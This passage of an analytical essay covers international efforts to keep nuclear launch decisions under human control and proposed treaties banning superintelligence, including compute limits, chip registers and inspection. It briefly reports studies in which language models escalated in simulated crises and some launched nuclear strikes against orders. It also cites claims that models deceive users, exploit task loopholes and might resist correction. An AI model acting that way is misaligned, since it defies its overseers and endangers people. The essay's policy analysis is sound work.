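The broadest of these texts came from states without nuclear weapons. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico introduced it in October 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft. It demands human control and urges nuclear states to publish doctrines confirming that their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

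The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, names six of the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Pakistan said the resolution did not cover other dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons, or differences in how nuclear states run their command systems and how much they disclose.

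Three governments that had already promised human control therefore opposed a resolution demanding it. Their stated reason is plausible, because the resolution covers systems in which they want to use AI. They may also have wanted to avoid a precedent, as RSIS suggests that nuclear states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. Smaller countries wrote this broad resolution and the states it was meant to restrain refused to support it, whereas the superpowers wrote the narrow seabed ban themselves and the smaller countries grudgingly accepted it.

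Little has changed since. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB. At the end of 2026, four of the nine have made political statements, but there is no agreed definition of human control and no way to check it.

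### The parts of nuclear command where AI is welcome

In nuclear command, satellites and radars watch for an attack, analysts interpret the data, planners prepare options, and communication links carry launch orders to the crews. Armed forces want AI for much of this work. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission because they help it interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech arguing for limits on such uses.

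The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to sort information from all the armed services and speed up commanders' decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes that connection as one of the network's five official priorities. The connection would make it harder to separate nuclear from conventional systems, and therefore harder to say which software a ban should cover.

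AI in early warning is therefore comparable to the hydrophones on the seabed. Governments already depend on it and can reasonably argue that better analysis might expose a false alarm sooner. A promise about the launch decision does not restrict this use, so four nuclear powers could easily make that promise.

### How advice could settle the matter

A president who alone can order a launch still depends on what others report. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov could question the alarm because he knew the system was new and could see how many missiles it showed. An AI system that merged satellite,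 radar and intelligence data into a single assessment might make fewer mistakes, but it could also give an officer fewer details to question.

False alarms are a particular problem because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about ten attacks and 100 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9%, although the system is right on more than 99.9% of days. An officer who hears only that the system is "99% accurate" could badly misjudge the danger.

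Engineers would also struggle to establish the error rates. RSIS points out that little data exists for training or testing such systems, and that good results in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis. An enemy might tamper with the training data so that the system ignored certain threats. RSIS adds that operators under pressure may defer too readily to a machine because its advice looks more objective than a colleague's.

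Some safeguards could weaken without anyone noticing. The United States seeks to confirm an attack using both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. If one AI model interprets the data from both, a single error could produce two apparently independent confirmations.

Experts at a forum before the December conference warned that AI in defence systems could also leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Faster analysis gives a president more time to decide if the deadline stays the same, but less if commanders respond by planning for faster decisions.

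AI could also influence the choice of response, and experiments with language models give some reason for concern. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate early, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are now well behind the best ones, and the researchers had cast them as decision-makers instead of advisers. The results are weak evidence about a carefully tested military system, but they suggest testing whether a planning tool leans toward force when it ranks options.

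In all these cases a person still makes the decision. A president with five minutes, one recommended option and an assessment nobody in the room can check would satisfy the wording Biden and Xi agreed on. The 2022 pledge goes further by covering "informing" the decision, but a government could claim to comply whenever an officer read the AI's summary before passing it on. Human approval raises the same problem in AI targeting for conventional war, except that a nuclear decision allows no chance to learn from the first mistake.

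### Perimeter and the fear of a first strike

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, shows why a government might want to automate retaliation anyway. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could destroy Moscow within minutes and kill everyone with authority to order a response. An enemy who thought such a strike would prevent retaliation might be tempted to launch one. Perimeter was meant to ensure that retaliation would follow even if those leaders were dead.

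According to former Soviet officers, it worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on and so give permission in advance.
2. Sensors looked for light, shaking and radiation from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its links to the high command still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
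5. The officers could launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without the officers, but Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system, said the military rejected it. Western writers nonetheless often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty.

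Yarynich thought the system made war less likely because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation did not depend on an immediate decision. The argument has some merit, since the most dangerous response to a false alarm is to launch at once. But if an accident during a crisis had cut communications and triggered the sensors, only a few isolated officers could have stopped the system from firing by mistake.

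A ban that mentioned only AI would miss Perimeter, which needed only sensors and fixed rules, not AI in the modern sense. It is unclear whether a fully automatic version would have broken a promise of human control, because a human would have switched it on. The seabed treaty was much clearer, because a nuclear missile on the ocean floor was a breach regardless of what anyone had authorised beforehand.

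### How close is this to the seabed?

The banned option has little military value for most nuclear states because, much as on the seabed, they have better ways to achieve the same purpose. A state that worries about losing its leaders can keep missiles on submarines, which are likely to survive a first strike, and arrange for other people to take over. British prime ministers write letters to submarine commanders with instructions in case the government is destroyed. During the Cold War, the United States kept a general in the air at all times, ready to take command.

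Automation helps a state only if it makes retaliation more likely than existing arrangements do. Suppose that an attacker sees a 95% chance of retaliation from a state with missile submarines. Automation could add at most five percentage points, and a malfunction could then start a nuclear war. If all of a state's missiles depend on one bunker, the chance of retaliation might be 30%, and automation could raise it to 90%. That state's leaders might accept a considerable risk of accidents in return. North Korea is the most worrying example. A 2022 North Korean law requires an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

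Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but that is still more than the two that mattered on the seabed. The promise about AI in launch decisions has come mainly from states with little reason to break it. Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter launch system, and North Korea have not made it.

Their absence does less harm than it would in most arms control. Scharre and Lamberth consider reciprocity a key condition for restraint, because armies hold back mainly for fear that the enemy will reply in kind. But if Russia automated its retaliation, the United States would gain nothing by copying it, since a second automatic system would not protect anyone from the first. Keeping a person in charge of launch decisions makes sense for most states whatever their rivals do. Competition in early warning and analysis is different, because a slower side may fear being caught unprepared.

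Commercial stakes are as low as they were on the seabed. No company makes money from AI that replaces the president in launch decisions. Companies do sell AI for data analysis and command networks, but the narrow promise does not restrict those sales.

The main difference is that violations would be harder to observe. Building a large missile force on the seabed would have attracted attention, but launch software sits inside bunkers and isolated networks. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and current methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

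Even a reliable test would face the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspections that might reveal how to disable a nuclear command system would increase the fear of a disarming first strike, which is the main reason to automate retaliation.

### What an unverifiable promise can do

Weak verification can be acceptable when the banned option has little value, as it was on the seabed, and most nuclear states seem to have little to gain from cheating here. The promise requires them to give up almost nothing, but it still has some use. It gives officers and officials grounds to object if someone proposes connecting warning systems directly to launch systems, and it settles the principle before the technology makes such a connection more attractive. It also gives other governments a standard to cite, although nuclear states will probably resist attempts to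 extend it, judging by the 2025 votes.

The promise offers little protection against the states most tempted to automate. A government could build an automatic mode in secret, leave it off for years and switch it on within minutes in a crisis. A state may hide such a system even though a secret one cannot deter anybody. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and it became widely known in the West only in the 1990s. Leaders are more likely to keep the promise if they believe their forces and chain of command would survive an attack. Submarines, mobile missiles and restraint in threatening each other's leaders may therefore do more than inspection could to hold states to it.

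The promise could do harm if governments treated it as an answer to the wider problem. An AI system is more likely to contribute to nuclear war by giving a president misleading information than by making the launch decision itself, and the agreement between the United States and China does not cover misleading information. The 2022 pledge might, but the United States, Britain and France have said little publicly about which actions they count as "critical to informing" a decision.

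## Superintelligence: proposals to ban a system before it is built

The promises about nuclear launch decisions restrict how armed forces use AI they already have, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prohibit anyone from building it. Since no superintelligence exists, such a ban would be the closest AI equivalent to the freezes in Antarctica and on the seabed.

When the Seabed Treaty was signed in 1971, nobody was drilling missile silos into the ocean floor, but several of the world's most valuable companies are now trying to build superintelligence. They are taking the same steps they take to produce each new chatbot, and nobody knows which step would be the last safe one. The proposed bans would therefore prohibit work that these companies do every day.

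### The draft treaty, step by step

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty of fifteen articles and explains the reasons for each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit known for warning that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the treaty and try to bring in every other country.

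Article I of the draft prohibits the parties from developing superintelligence and requires them to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft instead limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

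| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers submit code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ |

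The limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many, and the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ by 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a wide margin because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Companies could keep running their existing models, but new training runs would shrink to less than a hundredth of the largest recent ones. To prevent superintelligence, the treaty would therefore have to scale back training that companies already do.

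Governments could enforce these limits only if they knew where the chips were. Each party would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that became the standard for AI in 2023. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move small clusters into monitored buildings. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The deadline looks optimistic, since the researchers' timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters.

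Inspectors would monitor registered sites continuously, using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the work that operators had declared. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Parties would also restrict research into better training methods and faster AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers to check compliance, and all parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

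Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could rent monitored chips remotely. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, a party could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres. The same would apply to a party that cheated. Members of the Antarctic Treaty, by comparison, commit only to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, to keep others from violating its principles.

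The United States and China would run the system through a council that decides by consensus, which weakens the inspection rules. Any party could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and if the council approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Either superpower could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas inspectors in Antarctica need nobody's permission. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to find sites that the other had not registered.

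### How the ban would end

The Antarctic and seabed treaties have no expiry date, and few governments have wanted one, because they had no plans for the weapons they gave up. By contrast, many people who want to ban superintelligence hope that someone will build it eventually, once researchers know how to control it. Scher and colleagues would wait for an established consensus that the control methods work, which they say could take decades.

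The draft treaty lets a party leave after 12 months' notice, during which it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage withdrawal, but also discourage the United States and China from joining.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) proposes an easier exit. Finke surveyed treaties on subjects from nuclear arms to the ozone layer and found that none specifies conditions for ending its restrictions. He recommends a five-year limit on computing power. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let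 it end. Any party could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading-edge data centre has taken that long, so parties would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone problem before agreeing on what to do about it. Finke would partly reverse that order by imposing restrictions first and setting the conditions for lifting them later. He admits that under a fixed term, companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race. The balloon declaration of 1899 also had a five-year term, and it ran out just as aircraft were becoming useful. Training methods and chips would probably improve in five years too, so governments would be deciding whether to renew the limit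 when breaking it had become more rewarding.

### Counting the chips

The chance of detecting a secret training run depends largely on how many chips it needs:

chips = total operations / (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

If a chip like the H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time takes about 29,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site needs roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use.

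Newer chips need less space and power for the same work. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers in 2025, performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second under similar assumptions and uses about two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Operations in a 100-day run | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (near the largest runs of 2025) | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 12,900 chips, 26 MW |
| 10²⁴ (the draft's ban) | 290 chips, 0.4 MW | 130 chips, 0.26 MW |
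| 10²³ (the limit for existing models) | 29 chips, 40 kW | 13 chips, 26 kW |
| 10²² (where monitoring begins) | 3 chips, 4 kW | 1 or 2 chips, 3 kW |

A run at the draft's upper limit uses about as much electricity as a large supermarket, so the register has to cover such small clusters. A single standard server with eight B200s exceeds the limit of 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which gives about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second from an H100. At that rate, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. It would therefore be slow to cheat with a cluster just under the limit, but someone could also combine unregistered chips. The researchers estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for more than 300 clusters of 290 chips.

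The locations of the largest sites would be well known, but a weekly inspection could come too late. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

### Visible buildings, hidden work

Satellites can spot the substations, power lines and waste heat of a large data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A state could claim that a large site was an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of power, but an inspector inside the building would immediately see that it wasn't. So outsiders could probably detect a run of 10²⁶ operations from the building alone, while a run of 10²⁴ would fit in a building they might overlook.

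In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, an AI data centre is fairly easy to distinguish from other buildings, but prohibited work inside it is hard to distinguish from permitted work. The same chips can train a new model, answer questions with an old one or run scientific simulations, and the building's electricity use shows only that they are running.

With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. Inspectors may therefore be able to limit training by requiring slow connections between chips, which would make training very inefficient but still let a company run its existing models. This works only as long as nobody learns to train well over slow connections, and the draft bans research on that. Another option is to build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to take two to five years, and they want inspectors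 on site until then.

### Better monitoring, better spying

Those inspectors would learn more than whether a training run was legal. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspection to AI and argues that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a modest deal in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let each other check them.

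Even limited records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is and which sites work for the armed forces. Monitors could learn more by combining these records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and AI makes this kind of analysis easier. A government also has to consider what a rival might extract from the stored data years later with better tools.

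Daley describes a vicious circle. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The nuclear test talks of 1963 are a precedent. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

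As a partial remedy, Daley recommends monitoring systems that let the inspected state verify what the systems collect and pass on. He acknowledges that nobody has shown such a system could withstand a hostile government.

A complete ban would avoid only part of the problem. Companies would have no secret training runs left to protect, and the Soviet Union made a similar argument about the seabed in 1969. But under the draft treaty the chips would stay in use, and some would do work for armies and intelligence agencies. The draft allows lighter physical inspection at these sensitive sites, which are also where a government would be most likely to hide a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues considered switching off all AI chips, which would leave much less to spy on, but decided that it was not worth the loss of useful services.

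### Limits that wear out

The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year as researchers improve their methods, whereas a missile silo on the seabed needs about as much concrete today as it did in 1971. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower its limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to less than one within three years.

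Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared in 2017. A jump of that size could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. The researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it could work here because perhaps 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies, and only hundreds of them are critical. But tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and a few people with ordinary computers may be enough to develop a new idea. Finding those people would require much more intrusive surveillance than finding data centres.

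Existing models are another gap. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Many companies publish theirs as "open-weight" models that users can download and modify, and no inspector could recover all the copies. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the public could download many of them. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and fits on a single H100.

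The draft accepts that people will keep using such models and restricts only their further training. It limits that training to 10²³ operations, 2% of what gpt-oss-120b took to train. This limit would prevent a major overhaul, but a developer with 29 H100s could reach it in 100 days, and a cluster that small would be hard to detect.

Copying also makes early detection essential. If other states discover a secret run after it has finished, they can seize the computers, but the model may already have been copied elsewhere. Daley adds that models can become more capable without new training, by using more computing power on each answer. A threshold for training would miss this. Scher and colleagues thought the problem manageable because, in August 2025, existing models seemed unable to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is out of date, since AI now writes most of the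 code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

### Two states or hundreds of laboratories

Very few states could compete at the frontier of AI. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, with no other country close. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China.

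The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. The draft's export controls depend on these bottlenecks, which a new producer would need years to get around. China is trying to do so with its own industry, so this leverage will weaken the longer an agreement takes.

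The number of capable actors also depends on where the treaty sets its limit. A handful of companies in two countries can afford runs well above 10²⁶ operations, while hundreds of companies, universities and government laboratories could assemble the 290 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴. A high limit would cover few actors, who would be easy to monitor, but it might allow a dangerous model. Lowering the limit would reduce that risk but make the treaty much harder to enforce. The seabed treaty had no such trade-off, because only two states could have built a significant missile force on the seabed and even one missile would have been a breach.

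Open-weight models give more countries the ability to develop advanced AI. The best of them are now Chinese and only months behind the leading American models. A country that could never train such a model can start from a published one and modify it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next one might need a couple of years. A deal between the two governments could therefore gain time, and they would have to use it to bring in everyone else.

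### What investors would lose

The treaties on Antarctica and the seabed cost companies almost nothing, but a ban on superintelligence would hurt some of the largest companies in history. Investors in a September 2025 funding round already valued Anthropic at about $183 billion, partly because they expected much better models.

The damage would spread beyond shareholders. The largest cloud companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and their share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect. A treaty that capped new models at a hundredth of the current size could cause losses for pension funds, insurers and banks, and governments would hear objections from all of them before signing.

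The loss would still be smaller than the companies' total value, because existing models could stay in service and the chips would keep earning money. A ban would also protect the firms with the best models from new competitors. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would welcome a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. No company can safely slow down alone, even though each may prefer that they all do.

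A ban on superintelligence is likely to become more expensive the longer governments wait, because each new data centre and each bond sold to finance AI adds people who would lose money under a ban. The Antarctic Treaty governments banned mining before any company had a mine there, but AI is already a commercial industry.

### What winning would be worth

On one view, superintelligence would be the most valuable military technology ever built. It could design weapons, break into an enemy's networks and plan operations faster than any human staff. It could also improve itself, so a lead of a few months might become permanent. A government that believed this would expect to gain enormously from cheating. In the simple model from the start, if G were 990 and L were 10, other states would need a 99% chance of catching the cheat to deter it. The draft's threat of military strikes is meant to raise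 L, but carrying it out against a nuclear power would risk nuclear war.

Daley similarly concludes that two governments may accept monitoring if neither expects a small lead to last. But a government that expects its lead to be decisive and lasting has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

On the other view, nobody would win, because nobody could control the system. Scher and colleagues give three main reasons. First, an automated training process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of weights, and nobody can read a goal from those weights or reliably put one in. Second, current models already deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Third, a system far more capable than people could resist correction, so its developers might have no chance to learn from their first serious mistake. The system might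 then wipe out humanity, including the country that built it, to remove a threat or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

The first two points are well supported. The third is a prediction about a system that nobody has seen, and faults in today's models do not prove that control is impossible. Some AI companies plan to use AI to solve the control problem, but Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems good enough to help might themselves be untrustworthy. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers surveyed put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. That figure does not show that most researchers think control will fail.

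A government does not have to be certain either way. Let q be the chance that it could control the system, V the value of having it under control, and C the cost of losing control. Building it then yields a gain of

G = qV − (1 − q)C

which is negative when C/V is greater than q/(1 − q). If q is 90%, the government should hold back only if it thinks losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. Most people would say that human extinction easily meets that test. But a leader who is 99% confident needs a ratio of 99, and one who regards the danger as a hoax would not hold back at all.

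The calculation also changes if the government expects a rival to build the system anyway. Restraint would then not prevent the catastrophe, and racing could look better unless haste made losing control more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* uses this logic to describe the race as a problem of trust. A credible treaty would remove the fear that a rival will build the system, but it would not persuade a government that disagreed about the danger.

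Both navies could compare a seabed silo with a submarine and reach the same conclusion about its military value, but the value of superintelligence depends on a forecast that nobody can test safely. If the pessimists are right, superintelligence has less military value than any weapon states have ever banned. To agree to a ban, governments would have to believe this before anyone had proved it.

### Red lines and the end-2026 deadline

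In September 2025, campaigners presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. Its website, *red lines*, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The call left governments to choose the limits. In a separate, more specific statement that autumn, tens of thousands of people asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

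The campaign kept raising the subject with officials. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a follow-up meeting in London in December 2025 with more than 140 participants from governments, companies and universities. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for such limits in September 2026. But with less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UN secretary-general asked them to establish safeguards within another year.

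The main obstacle is the US position. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Four days later he compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change. He also ruled out cooperation with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera story). Daley expects this attitude from a leader who thinks the lead is worth keeping.

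That same week, however, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start talking. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a new term for artificial intelligence in general, so despite their name, the talks are not necessarily about systems that surpass people. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but that statement does not commit China to anything.

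By early October Trump had again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). In November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit how capable AI may become.

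The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, warned that people might one day lose control of AI, but it does not commit China to a ban. China also has a strategic reason to favour limits, since a freeze would stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

Scher and colleagues expected no government to accept their full treaty soon, so they also described a gradual route. It starts with joint declarations and secure lines of communication, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only later. The talks agreed in September fit the early part of that route. The Antarctic and seabed treaties also began with limited contacts between rivals, but those governments had already decided they could do without the weapons.

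### Treaties borrowed in pieces

Scher and colleagues find a precedent for nearly every article of their proposed ban, anticipating the objection that no past ban resembles it. The Washington Naval Treaty made states scrap ships they already owned. A 1974 treaty between the superpowers set a numerical limit on a dangerous activity by capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles placed inspectors at the gates of missile factories, and a 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The blinding-laser protocol banned a weapon before it was used in war.

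These precedents show that states have accepted each kind of rule somewhere, as the researchers themselves say, but not that the rules would work for AI. No treaty has combined them. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspections, and the missile treaty covered weapons that both sides could count. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is usually considered a success even though four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since states negotiated it. If the pessimists are right about superintelligence, a single failure would defeat the whole purpose of a ban.

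Governments have sometimes agreed to measures without precedent. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty was the first to open a whole continent to foreign inspectors. Finke points out that international inspection of civilian nuclear plants was also new, and that states accepted it because they believed a nuclear war would be catastrophic. They had seen atomic bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Campaigners against blinding lasers could at least show photographs of soldiers blinded by gas. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can point to misbehaving chatbots, but these are much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do, and a convincing demonstration might kill everyone who could negotiate a ban.
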